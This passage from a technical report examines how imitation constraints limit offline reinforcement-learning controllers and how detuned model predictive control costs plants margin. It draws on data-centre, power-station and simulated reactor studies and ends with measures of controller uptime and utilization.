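where *a* is the recorded action. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second charges for distance from the record. They set λ to a constant α divided by the average size of Q, so that measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars changes nothing, and used α = 2.5. A larger α loosens the constraint. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts the weight on the squared error instead, so a larger α there tightens it, and readers comparing studies need to check which convention applies.

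In a hypothetical example, operators kept a valve at 60% in some state where the best position is 50%, and the value falls with the square of the distance from 50%. If the value term and the term for staying close to the operators' action have equal weight, the policy settles at 55%. It moves half the distance to the optimum but gets 75% of the possible saving, because the last few points towards such an optimum save little. If the best position is at a limit and each point towards it saves the same amount, moving half the distance brings only half the saving. Plants often earn most at a limit, so the second case may be more common.

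The second form is a divergence penalty, which compares probabilities of actions. If β(a|s) is the probability that operators take action *a* in state *s*, and π(a|s) the policy's, the training objective subtracts a multiple of a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / β(a|s) )

The KL divergence between the learned policy and the operators' past policy, β, becomes infinite if the learned policy ever takes an action that β never takes. It also ignores how far apart actions are, so if operators only ever used a setting of 50%, it treats 51% and 90% as equally far from past practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other, so 51% counts as a small deviation. According to the paper,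 β usually has to be estimated from the records.

A hard band, which lets the policy choose any position within, say, 3 points of the existing controller's output, is easier to explain in a control room. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) takes a similar approach. It applies small, limited changes to the supply temperatures and flows in ten-minute records from the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, then checks that the result still resembles the data. The reported savings are estimates from a fitted model.

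The last form penalizes unfamiliar combinations of state and action. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) train a network to compress and reconstruct the combinations in past runs. The network reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly, so they use its reconstruction error as the penalty. At each step, a numerical solver picks the action with the best estimated value after subtracting this penalty and another for large moves. The controller can follow any past run that suits the current situation, whereas a squared-error term pulls it towards the average of past runs.

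### A ceiling on the gain

A policy that must stay near the operators can improve on them only so much, and for probabilities the limit follows from a standard result, the performance difference identity. It uses these quantities:

- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much.
- V_β(s) is the expected discounted return from state *s* if the operators carry on as usual.
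- Q_β(s, a) is the return from taking action *a* once and then going back to the operators' practice.
- A_β(s, a) = Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s) is the advantage, the amount by which that single action beats the operators' usual mix of actions.

The identity states that the gain of a new policy π from a starting state s₀ is

V_π(s₀) − V_β(s₀) = (1/(1 − γ)) × average over the states π visits of Σ π(a|s) A_β(s, a)

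with earlier visits counting more. In words, the gain is the sum of the one-step advantages that the new policy collects along its own path.

Averaged over the operators' own choices, the advantage is zero by definition. Subtracting Σ β(a|s) A_β(s, a) therefore changes nothing, and the sum becomes Σ (π(a|s) − β(a|s)) A_β(s, a). If A_max is the largest advantage in absolute size, this can't exceed A_max × Σ |π(a|s) − β(a|s)|. Half of that last sum is the total variation between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If it is at most ε in every state, then

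V_π(s₀) − V_β(s₀) ≤ 2 ε A_max / (1 − γ)

Suppose a policy makes one decision an hour, with γ = 0.99, and no single action is worth more than $10 above or below the operators' usual practice. If the policy may differ from the operators by ε = 0.05, for example by making the same choice as they would 95% of the time, the ceiling on its discounted savings over all future hours is 2 × 0.05 × 10 / 0.01 = $100. A steady saving of $1 an hour has the same discounted sum, so the policy can save at most $24 a day. If an unrestricted controller would save $100 a day, *r*, the share of margin kept, can't exceed 0.24. The ceiling would allow the full saving only if ε were at least 0.21.

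Actual gains will usually be smaller, because reaching the ceiling would mean moving that 5% from the worst action to the best one in every state. By the same argument, this policy can't cost more than $24 a day above the operators' practice. A company that fears a bad policy more than it values a good one may accept the smaller gains in exchange for that limit.

A standard inequality, total variation ≤ √(KL/2), connects a divergence penalty to the ceiling. If the KL divergence is 0.005 in every state, ε is at most 0.05. But training usually controls only the average divergence over recorded states, and the policy may visit states that were not recorded.

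Total variation is a poor measure for valves. If the old controller always opens a valve to 50% and the new one always opens it to 51%, the two never take the same action and ε is 1. Distance works better for a hard band. If moving the valve by one point changes Q_β by at most *L*, and the policy stays within *d* points of the old controller, the gain is at most L d / (1 − γ). With *L* at $0.50 and a band of 3 points, the limit is $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. Given a reasonable estimate of *L*, an engineer can use this formula to choose the band's width before training.

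### Why a looser constraint can do worse

Performance often collapses as the constraint loosens, even though these ceilings never fall, because the estimate of Q is wrong where the records are thin. If operators always kept the steam valve between 40% and 60%, the records contain no evidence about 90%, so the estimate there is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and training favors the highest estimates, so it selects these errors and carries them into its estimates for earlier states. The errors go uncorrected because a policy that learns only from records cannot try 90%, which would soon reveal the mistake.

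Fujimoto and Gu tested this on simulated robots. When they removed the imitation term, the policies performed badly except on some data sets of random actions, which presumably cover far more of what the robot can do. When they varied α, results at 2 and 3 were nearly the same. At 1, which gives more weight to imitation, and at 4, which gives more weight to the estimated value, performance fell on some tasks and held steady on many others. So the constraint helped up to a point and then hurt, but a fairly wide range of α worked well.

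How strictly a controller should be kept to recorded actions depends on the records. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) learned a simulator from records and trained the policy partly in it, reducing the reward for simulated steps that the records barely covered. They tried counting the rarest 10%, 40% or 70% of recorded combinations of situation and action as too thinly covered. The 40% threshold worked best on records from a single half-trained policy, and the 10% threshold worked best on more varied records. An older algorithm that uses a learned simulator without such penalties scored 140 against their 1,264 on the one-legged robot Hopper with the narrow records, but 5,593 against 5,790 on HalfCheetah with the varied records.

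In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller on the start-up of a simulated polymerization reactor. The records covered 100 start-ups of 100 hours each, run by proportional-integral controllers with randomly chosen settings. The learned controller estimates both the return μ of an action and the uncertainty σ of that estimate, and maximizes μ − κσ minus a small penalty for movement. A larger κ makes the constraint stronger. At κ = 0, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. At κ = 3, none failed, and the median return was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the records.

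Without the familiarity penalty, the original HOFLON controller failed in 4 of 15 start-ups. This was surprising because the penalty varied about ten thousand times less than the estimated return. The penalty apparently mattered only when several actions had almost equal estimated returns, which must happen often enough to change the outcome.

Caution may have reduced the performance of a second version of the uncertainty-based controller. It needed a κ of at least 3 to stay within the recorded conditions once the reactor was steady, and it then settled 2.0 K from its temperature target. By the study's reward formula, that offset lowers the steady-state reward by about 1.3%. It is unclear whether the constraint caused the offset, and for some products a 2 K error would be much more harmful than the formula implies.

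An engineer can't easily find the best weight without a simulator. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated how the expected best score rises with the number of trained policies tried. For TD3+BC, trained on expert records to hammer a nail with a simulated robot hand, the expected score was 60 with one policy and 119 with the best of five. On a plant, each of the five policies would need its own trial, and training on records was supposed to avoid such trials. Some methods estimate a policy's performance from old records, but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls them underexplored in process control.

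### Cooling in a data centre

The longest published plant trial of a policy with an imitation term ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 at a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the policy to control the fans and cold-water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units in each of two server rooms. They trained it on 15 to 20 months of records, using the TD3+BC objective plus a term that rewards physically consistent behaviour.

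The baseline was the units' existing PID control, which engineers had tuned by hand and ran cautiously. The table gives the air-cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller and period | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, two days in May | 4.3–4.4 | 6.0 |
| Learned policy on 4 units, three days in May | 3.6–3.7 | 5.2 |
| Learned policy on 6 units, six days in September | 3.6 | 5.1 |
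| Learned policy on all units, one to two days in autumn | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The reductions range from 14% to 21%, and the cold aisles stayed below their temperature limit throughout. The largest figures compare autumn runs with a baseline from May, so part of the difference could be seasonal. In a better comparison, four units in Room B ran the policy for two weeks and then PID for the next two. The policy used a smaller share of energy at every server load. The figures cover only the air side, and the policy opened the water valves slightly further, which could have shifted work to the chillers, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the water temperature.

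The researchers did not run an unconstrained version in the server rooms, where the operator tolerates no overheating. The 14–21% energy saving is therefore measured against PID, and it is unknown how much the constraint reduced it. When they tuned α between 2.5 and 10, raising it within reason saved somewhat more energy, so the constraint did reduce the saving at its tighter settings, but they give no figures.

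The other clue comes from a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where each method ran for six hours at each of three loads. One method was an older algorithm with no constraint, trained on the same records. The paper first lists it among the methods that used less energy, but then reports that the constrained policy was the most efficient at every load, so it is unclear which of the two used less energy. They didn't provide the same cooling anyway, because the unconstrained algorithm let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit.

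The constraint may not have hurt performance much here. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a policy can save a lot of energy while staying near the recorded speeds. If the fans used all of the energy, a 16% cut would require them to run only about 6% slower.

However, the policy did not behave like the old controller. Under PID, several fans ran at almost the same speed for long periods, while the policy adjusted them continually, even though the system averaged the policy's last five outputs to smooth the commands. A person used to flat lines on the fan chart would notice at once. Closeness in training is averaged over the records, so it doesn't guarantee that the pattern over a day will look familiar.

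### Combustion in coal-fired power stations

DeepThermal recommends settings for coal feeders, air valves and other equipment to the operators of coal-fired generating units, who make the changes themselves. It trains on one or two years of records from more than 800 sensors. The display shows each recommendation below the current setting, in yellow if the two differ by a medium amount and in red if they differ by a large amount.

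The published tests took place at two stations, Nanning and Langfang, at loads between 200 and 310 megawatts. In six tests of one to two hours, the peak gain in combustion efficiency over the starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, with the largest gain taking efficiency from 93.34% to 93.99%. According to the DeepThermal team, a gain of half a point on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year, so a constraint that reduced such a gain by a fifth would increase coal use by about 800 tonnes a year.

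The tests are weak evidence. The baseline is a single starting value, which a fluctuating quantity will usually exceed at some point in an hour. There was no matching period in which operators worked without the advice, and the comparison with an unpenalized policy was run only on the simulated robots, not on a generating unit. The tests therefore measure a gain over the operators' starting point but do not estimate how much performance was given up by staying close to their past actions.

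### Chemical plants and heating networks

There is even less evidence from process plants. Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on the reactor start-up and on a paper machine changing from one grade to another. On average it beat the best past run in both. It can do this while staying near the records because it may follow one run at first and a different run later. It also beat implicit Q-learning, a common offline method that never evaluates an unrecorded action. Past runs and implicit Q-learning are both tied to the records, so these comparisons again measure improvement over past operation. Only the later reactor tests by Chan and colleagues removed the constraint, and because the unconstrained controllers often failed, *r* has no useful meaning there.

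The process-control survey describes one industrial case, the temperature control of a dividing-wall column, a distillation column whose internal partition lets it separate three products in one vessel. The researchers trained a policy on operating records with a method that keeps the estimated value of unrecorded actions low, then tuned it further on the plant. The survey calls this successful but reports no baseline, duration or saving, and no results for a policy trained without the constraint. The tuning on the plant is still interesting because new experience can correct the estimates for overrated actions and allow the constraint to loosen.

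*On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Control for Optimal Energy Sharing and Temperature Regulation* (2025) presents a district heating controller that learns from its own actions, without operator records, so it has no imitation constraint whose effect on performance could be measured. Comparable plant results for water networks are hard to find.

### Whose habits the policy copies

Imitation reproduces the faults in the records along with the skill. Suppose that before a rise in feed, one shift opens the column's steam valve to 60% early and another holds it at 40% until the temperature drops. A squared-error term is smallest at the average, so it pulls the policy toward 50%, which neither shift ever used and operators on both might find strange. A familiarity penalty avoids this problem because both 40% and 60% count as familiar, so the policy can choose the one with the higher estimated value.

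*Expert or not?* (2025) notes that cloning can perform poorly when records mix expert and irrelevant behaviour, and that offline reinforcement learning can combine the useful parts of several mediocre runs. Fujimoto and Gu's results show how large the difference can be. The table averages their scores over three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Source of the records | Cloning only | TD3+BC |
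|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4 | 8 |
| Half-trained policy | 26 | 74 |
| Everything tried on the way to a half-trained policy | 21 | 33 |
| Half-trained policy and expert, mixed | 56 | 104 |
| Expert | 91 | 108 |

Cloning operators' past actions loses performance unless the records come from an expert. Adding the actions' estimated value to the training objective recovers much of that loss when a good part of the data shows competent control, but little when most of it shows poor control.

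Wide safety margins are harder to correct. If every shift kept the distillate at 97% purity when customers require 95%, the records contain no operation at 95.5%, and the constraint treats that region as unfamiliar however profitable it is. Selecting the best shift doesn't help because they all kept the margin. In the records of Chan and colleagues, the coolant temperature stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in all 100 start-ups, although the controller could have set it anywhere from 280 to 400 K. The data centre had the same problem because its operators seldom changed the temperature setpoints, so fan speeds and valve positions covered a narrow range.

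Operators also act on information that the sensors miss, such as a phone call about a pump on the next unit. The resulting move looks arbitrary in the records, and the policy may learn to repeat it when there is no reason to.

Plants can widen their records deliberately. Operators could hold the column at 96.5% for a few days, then at 96%, under supervision, so that the next policy has evidence about both. Retraining also widens the records. Zhan and colleagues and the DeepThermal team both designed their systems to be retrained every few months on new records, which include the learned policy's own behaviour. If each round allows a shift of 3 points from the latest practice, four rounds allow a total shift of up to 12 points. The ceiling then applies to each round separately, and operators have months to get used to each shift.

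### Separating the constraint from the shortage of data

The comparison missing from these studies requires a simulator and four policies. Two learn by trial and error in the simulator, one with the imitation constraint and one without. The other two learn only from records of the existing controller running in the same simulator, again with and without the constraint. The figures below are invented daily costs for a plant that costs $1,000 a day to run under its existing controller.

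| | Learns by trial and error | Learns only from records |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | $900 | $1,100 |
| With the constraint | $930 | $945 |

The left-hand column shows that staying close to past practice costs $30 a day once the policy has enough experience, which makes *r* 0.70. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the constraint saves $155 a day, and the reactor study is a comparison of this kind. The $15 difference between the two constrained policies is the cost of learning from records alone, which more varied data could reduce.

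Chan and colleagues have published their simulator, records and trained controllers, so anyone could add the two policies that learn by trial and error. The constraint should have the same weight and reference behaviour in both columns. Recording how far each constrained policy strays from past practice would also be useful, because a weight that keeps one policy within 2 points of the old valve position may let the other move 10 points away.

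## What detuned model predictive control has cost

Comparisons between restricted and unrestricted learned controllers are recent and mostly simulated, but plants have made a similar tradeoff with model predictive control (MPC) since the 1980s. The Oil & Gas Journal article on monitoring counted more than 5,000 MPC applications worldwide by 2008. Engineers often detune these controllers, running them more slowly than their best setting, partly because their internal models are never exact and a slow controller tolerates the errors better, and partly because operators are more comfortable with moves of the size they would make themselves. An engineer can change an MPC setting in a minute, but adding a new smoothness penalty to a learned controller requires retraining the policy.

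### What move suppression does

At each step, MPC looks for the sequence of future moves that minimizes

J = Σ q (ŷᵢ − y_sp)² + Σ s (Δuⱼ)²

subject to the limits on every variable. Here ŷᵢ is the predicted value of the controlled variable *i* steps ahead, y_sp is its setpoint, and Δuⱼ is the change in the manipulated variable at step *j*. The weight *q* charges for missing the setpoint. The weight *s* is the move suppression, which charges for every change in the valve or flow.

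A simple process shows the effect of raising *s*. Suppose that a purity drifts by a random amount each minute, that a valve move takes full effect within the next minute, and that *q* is 1. If the controller looks far enough ahead, its best policy is to correct a fraction 2/(1 + √(1 + 4s)) of the deviation every minute. The table gives the resulting standard deviations, in units of the random drift per minute. The last column assumes that the purity responds to the valve 1.8 times as strongly as the controller's model predicts.

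| Move suppression *s* | Share of deviation corrected per minute | Purity deviation, exact model | Valve moves, exact model | Purity deviation, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.15 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 25% | 1.51 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| 90 | 10% | 2.29 | 0.23 | 1.75 |

With an exact model, the first increase in move suppression cuts the valve moves by 42% and makes the purity only 15% less steady. A later increase in the weight, from 12 to 90, cuts the moves by a further 39% but adds 52% to the purity deviation.

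With the wrong model, the controller without move suppression overcorrects every time, so the purity swings. Both of the moderately detuned controllers hold it better. If the real response were twice as strong as the model's, the unsuppressed controller would never settle. An engineer who doesn't trust the model therefore has a good reason to detune, apart from what the operators would like.

### The LQG trade-off curve

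The third and fourth columns of the table trace a curve, with steadier purity at one end and a quieter valve at the other. Engineers calculate such curves for real processes with linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which assumes a linear model, squared penalties and normally distributed noise. Zhao, Su and colleagues (2008), in *LQG benchmarking for Economic Control Performance*, use the objective

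J(λ) = E(y²) + λ E(u²)

where E is the average over time, and *y* and *u* are the deviations of the controlled and manipulated variables from their averages. (This version charges for how far the valve strays from its average position, and move suppression charges for how much it moves at each step.) The engineer picks a value of λ, computes the best controller for it, and works out the variances of *y* and *u* that this controller would produce. Repeating this for many values of λ gives the lowest output variance achievable for each level of input variance. If the process is linear and the model is exact, no controller can do better than the curve.

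The curve ends at λ = 0 with minimum variance control, which keeps the output as steady as possible. Zhao and colleagues call this an unrealistic benchmark because it requires excessive valve movement and performs poorly when the model has errors. Detuning moves a controller along the curve, reducing valve movement and increasing output variance.

Many controllers aren't on the trade-off curve. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, an ordinary proportional-integral loop produced a standard deviation of 2.21 in the output and 0.63 in the input. The LQG controller they selected reduced these to 1.96 and 0.47, making both the output and the valve steadier. Before accepting a slow controller in exchange for calm valves, an engineer should check whether better tuning would steady both the valves and the purity.

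### From variance to money

Variance turns into money through the back-off, which the usual rule sets in proportion to the standard deviation σ:

average = limit − kσ

With *k* = 2 and normally distributed fluctuations, the variable crosses the limit about 2.3% of the time.

Suppose a column can process up to 100 tonnes an hour before it floods, and each extra tonne earns $5. The table compares its operation before MPC, with a well-tuned MPC, and with the same MPC after detuning.

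| Controller | σ (t/h) | Average feed (t/h) | Gain over 8,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MPC | 2.0 | 96 | – |
| MPC, well tuned | 1.0 | 98 | $80,000 |
| MPC, detuned | 1.5 | 97 | $40,000 |

Detuning gives up half the margin, so *r*, the share of margin kept, is 0.5. Because *k*, the limit and the price all cancel, *r* depends only on the three standard deviations:

r = (σ_before − σ_detuned) / (σ_before − σ_tuned)

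The best *k* is not always 2. In *Performance Monitoring for Model Predictive Control Maintenance* (2013), Modén and Lundh, engineers at the automation company ABB, balance the cost of staying away from a limit against the cost of crossing it. If each unit of back-off costs c_b an hour and each hour beyond the limit costs *c*, the most profitable back-off is

b* = σ √(2 ln(c / (c_b σ √(2π))))

For the column, c_b is $5. If an hour of flooding costs $100, the best back-offs are 2.0 tonnes for the well-tuned controller, 2.7 for the detuned one and 3.3 for the control used before MPC. With the cost of flooding included, *r* is 0.47, so the simple rule is close enough here.

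A steadier process also gives operators more freedom in choosing a setpoint. In an example by Modén and Lundh, a plant with a standard deviation of 0.2 reaches its required profit with any back-off between 0.3 and 1.0. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it barely reaches that profit, and only with a back-off of 0.85. Above 0.4, no setpoint reaches it.

Detuning could raise profit on a column whose only active limit is on a manipulated variable, such as its steam supply. Zhao and colleagues keep the average input three standard deviations from its limits, because a valve can't open beyond 100%. If a well-tuned controller moves a steam valve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the valve can average 91% open. If detuning cut the standard deviation to 1.5 points, the valve could average 95.5%.

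### What simulated studies found

Three published assessments estimate how much of the available gain a plant could get without improving its control. Each first calculates the gain from moving the average operating point as close to the limits as the existing fluctuations allow, then repeats the calculation with the smaller fluctuations of an LQG controller.

*Economic performance assessment with optimized LQG benchmarking in MIMO systems* (Marshman, Chmelyk and colleagues, 2010) studies a four-stage evaporator. *Data-driven LQG Benchmaking for Economic Performance Assessment of Advanced Process Control Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2011) studies a small pilot plant with three inputs and three outputs. The distillation column example in the table also comes from Zhao and colleagues. Each study uses its own unit of profit, so only the table's last column can be compared across studies.

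| Simulated plant | Existing controller | Gain from moving the operating point | Gain from moving it and improving control | First gain as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | MPC | 0.052 | 0.131 | 40% |
| Pilot plant | MPC | 15.6 | 65.9 | 24% |
| Evaporator | PID | 2.15% | 8.53% | 25% |

Between 60% and 76% of the available gain depended on better control. These figures are upper estimates of what retuning can achieve, because the LQG controller has an accurate model and well-behaved noise. When Xu and colleagues reran the pilot plant with the recommended settings, the gains were 9.8 and 52.1, smaller than the calculated 15.6 and 65.9.

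The existing controllers also weren't good controllers that had been deliberately detuned. The column's MPC could change reflux and boilup by at most 0.03 units per step within a permitted range of 10 units, so crossing that range would take at least 333 steps. But the study doesn't test how much of the loss came from this limit.

The size of the gains depends more on the starting points than on MPC. On the pilot plant, the calculated improvement is 28% of the original profit index, mostly because flow rises from 41.7 to 55.3. Few real plants run so far below their capacity. The single loop's stated limits would also allow a much higher output than the reported optimum, and the column's reported operating points don't match its gains, so the 40% is only a rough figure.

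In the evaporator study's first calculation, the LQG controller most tightly controlled the variables with the highest prices, including product concentration, which was far from its limits. Marshman and colleagues then chose the weights by their effect on profit, and the controller most tightly controlled the variables that were at their limits. Profit rose by another 0.43% of the original figure, or $122.40 an hour. It follows that engineers can detune a variable that is far from every limit with little or no loss of profit, unless its movement disturbs a variable that is close to one. They could give operators gentle moves on the detuned variables and keep fast moves for the few variables that limit production.

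### Moving limits and setpoints

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise*, directly measured the cost of back-off on a simulated stirred reactor. They compared tracking MPC, which steers towards a fixed target, with economic MPC, which minimizes operating cost without a target. To keep noise from pushing the reactor past its lower limits on concentration and temperature, they moved the economic controller's limits and the tracking controller's target inwards by three standard deviations.

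| Lower temperature limit | Loss, economic MPC | Loss, tracking MPC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 K | 0.50% | 0.87% |
| 600 K | 1.17% | 0.77% |

These percentages are shares of the cost used in this test, which is the concentration plus the temperature in kelvin, not shares of profit. A loss of 0.50% therefore means that the reactor ran about 2.5 degrees hotter than the limit. If the temperature were in degrees Celsius, the same loss would be about 1.1%.

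At the 500 K limit, tracking MPC responded far more weakly to temperature errors than economic MPC did. The temperature's standard deviation was 1.43 K under tracking MPC and 0.82 K under economic MPC, so tracking MPC needed a correspondingly larger back-off, as sluggish controllers usually do. The weaker response helped in another test, where the reactor was away from its limits and most of the noise was in the measurements. Tracking MPC moved the inputs less, held both concentration and temperature steadier, and had a 1% lower cost, because the more aggressive economic MPC was reacting to sensor errors. When Liu and colleagues changed the cost function, economic MPC had the lower cost, by about 1%.

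A much harsher simulation shows the effect of ignoring a controller's limitations when choosing where to run a plant. In *ARRTOC*, Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2023) modelled an evaporator with three proportional-integral loops and no MPC. Its most profitable steady operating point earns $89.03 a second and is where three limits meet. They tuned the loops in seven ways, giving the tuning program between 10 and 1,000 attempts, and then disturbed the feed. With the worst tuning, the evaporator earned only $23.01 a second at that point, because it spent nearly 70% of the time beyond a limit and they counted those periods as earning nothing. Even with the best tuning, it broke a limit about 40% of the time.

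They then chose a safer setpoint for each tuning, based on the largest deviations it had allowed in a trial.

| Attempts at tuning | Overall tracking error | Largest deviation in product composition | New composition setpoint (limit 0.90) | Expected profit ($/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,142 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 58.08 |
| 25 | 2,700 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 51.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,783 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 79.61 |

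Each hundredth of back-off in composition costs about $2.40 a second, so the tuning that controls composition most loosely costs the most. The tuning with 25 attempts has a lower overall error than the one with 10, but it controls composition worse and would earn less. An overall tracking score can therefore fail to reflect the loss, as can a general measure of smoothness.

The badly tuned controller earned $49.55 a second at the safer setpoint, more than twice what it earned at the theoretical optimum. A plant that detunes its controller without increasing the back-off may therefore lose more than the simple formula predicts. However, the disturbances were extreme, with the standard deviation of the feed flow at 80% of its average, so the dollar losses are probably far larger than a normal plant would see.

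Too much back-off also lowers production. In a simulated bioreactor, Ahmed and colleagues found that all ten runs at the theoretical optimum of 9.0 kg of biomass per cubic metre ended in washout, when the flow carries the microorganisms away and production stops. A setpoint of 8.5 prevented this in every run. The usual rule of thumb gave 8.0, which was equally safe, but production was 10% higher at 8.5.

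### What plants report

These losses all come from simulators, and the figures for real plants are much coarser. In the column example, the well-tuned controller cuts the standard deviation by 50%, the typical figure in the Oil & Gas Journal article, and the detuned one cuts it by 25%. If the article's benefit of 1.4% of operating costs came entirely from reducing back-off, a plant that detuned this much would lose half of it, or 0.7%, which is $700,000 a year for a plant that costs $100 million a year to run. This estimate relies on averages from a vendor's employees, and none of these studies measured a real plant's profit before and after retuning.

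Like the article, Modén and Lundh say that the benefits decline after commissioning. They add that the model often stops matching the plant within a couple of years. They suggest updating it when the average daily loss since the last update, including the cost of the new update, equals the current daily loss. If the daily loss grows steadily, this happens when the total loss since the last update equals the cost of the next one. For example, if the daily loss grows by $10 every month and an update costs $21,600, their rule gives one update a year.

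Deliberate detuning, by contrast, loses a constant amount from the first day. If the loss is $40,000 a year, as in the column example, retuning for $21,600 would pay for itself in about six and a half months, provided the operators accepted the faster moves. The usual monitoring may miss this loss because engineers tend to use the variability just after commissioning as their benchmark, so a controller that was already detuned then will appear to perform as expected.

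Measuring the cost of detuning on a plant should be much easier than comparing two learned controllers. The engineer can alternate between two values of the move suppression weight from week to week and keep everything else the same. Estimating a standard deviation also takes less data than estimating a cost. With 50 independent readings at each setting, the standard error of σ is about 10%, which is enough to tell 1.0 from 1.5 and calculate the back-off that each setting allows. The financial effect is still only a prediction, so the engineer should then move the setpoint and check that the average follows.

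### Kern's case for detuning

Allan Kern, a control engineer who ran the automation group at a Middle Eastern refinery from 2001 to 2008, thinks plants were right to detune. In *Multivariable Control Performance*, which the International Society of Automation took from a 2014 magazine article, he points out that operators were controlling many variables at once long before computers, adjusting the available valves and setpoints to keep the process within its limits and improve its economics. MPC recast this work as a mathematical problem that needs dozens or hundreds of detailed models. The crude oil column in the Oil & Gas Journal article, for example, has 40 manipulated and 94 controlled variables, or up to 3,760 pairs to model.

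This approach rests on several assumptions that Kern considers largely incorrect: that accurate models are easy to obtain, that more models give a better result, and that ideal tuning is naturally preferable to detuned behaviour. He says that in almost every application, engineers end up adapting the controller to the operating team's practice, mainly by detuning it. If so, they might as well design it around that practice from the start.

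His proposed controller doesn't need detailed models. It needs three things that the operating team already knows:

- the direction in which each important variable responds to a move
- a cautious move size for each manipulated variable
- the order in which to pursue the economic goals

The controller makes small moves in the right direction and stops as the process approaches its limit or target. On a distillation column, it might close the steam valve by 0.2 points a minute until the distillate purity comes close to its minimum. Kern says that a team could specify this controller in a meeting, without plant tests, and that it would behave much like a well-designed, suitably detuned MPC. Operators would have little trouble recognizing its moves, because they make the same moves themselves, though less regularly.

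He gives no profit figures. His argument is also more about reliability than about the best result in any one hour, since he believes most MPC applications have delivered only part of their promised value and installation costs have remained high.

### Where the two sides disagree

The opposing case follows from the back-off formula. A slow controller has to stay further from the limit, which reduces the plant's performance in every hour of operation. Kern accepts that detuned controllers move slowly towards limits, but he disagrees with the LQG studies about several facts that could be checked at plants.

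One open question is how accurate the models are in practice. The LQG curve assumes an exact model. In the first table of this section, a model that is wrong by a factor of 1.8 makes the fastest controller worse than one that corrects only a quarter of each deviation. Kern thinks that poor models are normal. Modén and Lundh agree that models become less accurate with time but expect updates to solve the problem, while Kern doubts that plants will ever manage the upkeep. Records of prediction errors from many controllers over several years would help settle the question.

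The sides also differ on how good operating practice already is. According to Kern, operating teams know the correct action in any given situation. All three simulated assessments found a gain from moving the operating point alone, which suggests the opposite, but the researchers chose the starting points. On a real plant, an engineer can check by dividing the distance between the average and the limit by σ. A result of 4 or 5 would mean that the team could make more money by operating closer to the limit, even with the present controller. The correct action can also change with prices. In the column modelled by Jacobsen and Skogestad, the best bottoms purity depended on the energy price, and a fixed list of priorities would not reflect such a change unless somebody updated it.

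The performance lost to detuning depends mostly on how quickly disturbances develop. If purity drifts steadily by 0.02 units a minute, the controller that corrects a quarter of the deviation each minute lags by only 0.08 units, and the fastest one by 0.02. That difference would matter at hardly any plant. After a sudden jump, however, the slower controller accumulates four times as much deviation before it recovers.

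A controller with fixed move sizes can be slower still. Suppose a jump in feed requires 6 more points of steam. At 0.2 points a minute, the valve needs 30 minutes to make the change, and the column may make off-specification product all that time. One such jump a week would affect about 0.3% of operating hours, well below the 2.3% that a back-off of two standard deviations already allows. Eight jumps a week would use up that 2.3%, and the plant would have to run further from its limit or let the operators move the valve themselves.

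## How much of the time controllers are left running, and why

When a column needs steam faster than its controller supplies it, an operator may take the steam valve out of the controller, or switch the whole controller off, and add the steam by hand. The plant earns none of the optimization margin while the controller is off, and it can earn very little while the controller is on if operators have left it almost no room to adjust the process. Engineers therefore need a separate measure for each situation.

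### Uptime and effective utilization

Uptime, which industry also calls the service factor, is the share of available operating time in which the controller is on:

uptime = hours on / hours in which the controller could have been on

A controller's reported uptime depends on which hours the engineer counts as available. Suppose a controller ran for 6,700 of the 8,000 hours its unit ran in a year. Its uptime is 84% of those hours but only 76% of all 8,760 hours in the year. An engineer who excludes 560 hours of start-ups and analyser repairs from the 8,000 can report 90%.

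Effective utilization is the share of a running controller's manipulated variables that it is actually free to move. The 2008 Oil & Gas Journal article on monitoring calls it a better measure than whether the controller is on, and suggests calculating it for each variable and combining the results with weights. One simple version is

E = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of the controller's running time in which it could move manipulated variable *i*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The table shows an invented day on a distillation column whose controller was on for 23 of 24 hours.

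| Manipulated variable | What happened | Share of running time free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Feed rate | An operator took it out of the controller | 0% |
| Reflux | An operator set its upper and lower limits almost equal | 0% |
| Steam | The valve was fully open for a quarter of the time | 75% |
| Cooling water | Nothing unusual | 100% |

Uptime was 96%, but with equal weights the effective utilization was 44%.

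The steam valve shouldn't count against the controller, though. In the column modelled by Jacobsen and Skogestad, the most profitable operation at high feed rates holds boilup at its maximum, so the optimizer may be meant to keep the valve fully open. Counting only the limits that operators have narrowed since commissioning is more useful, and gives the column an effective utilization of 50%.

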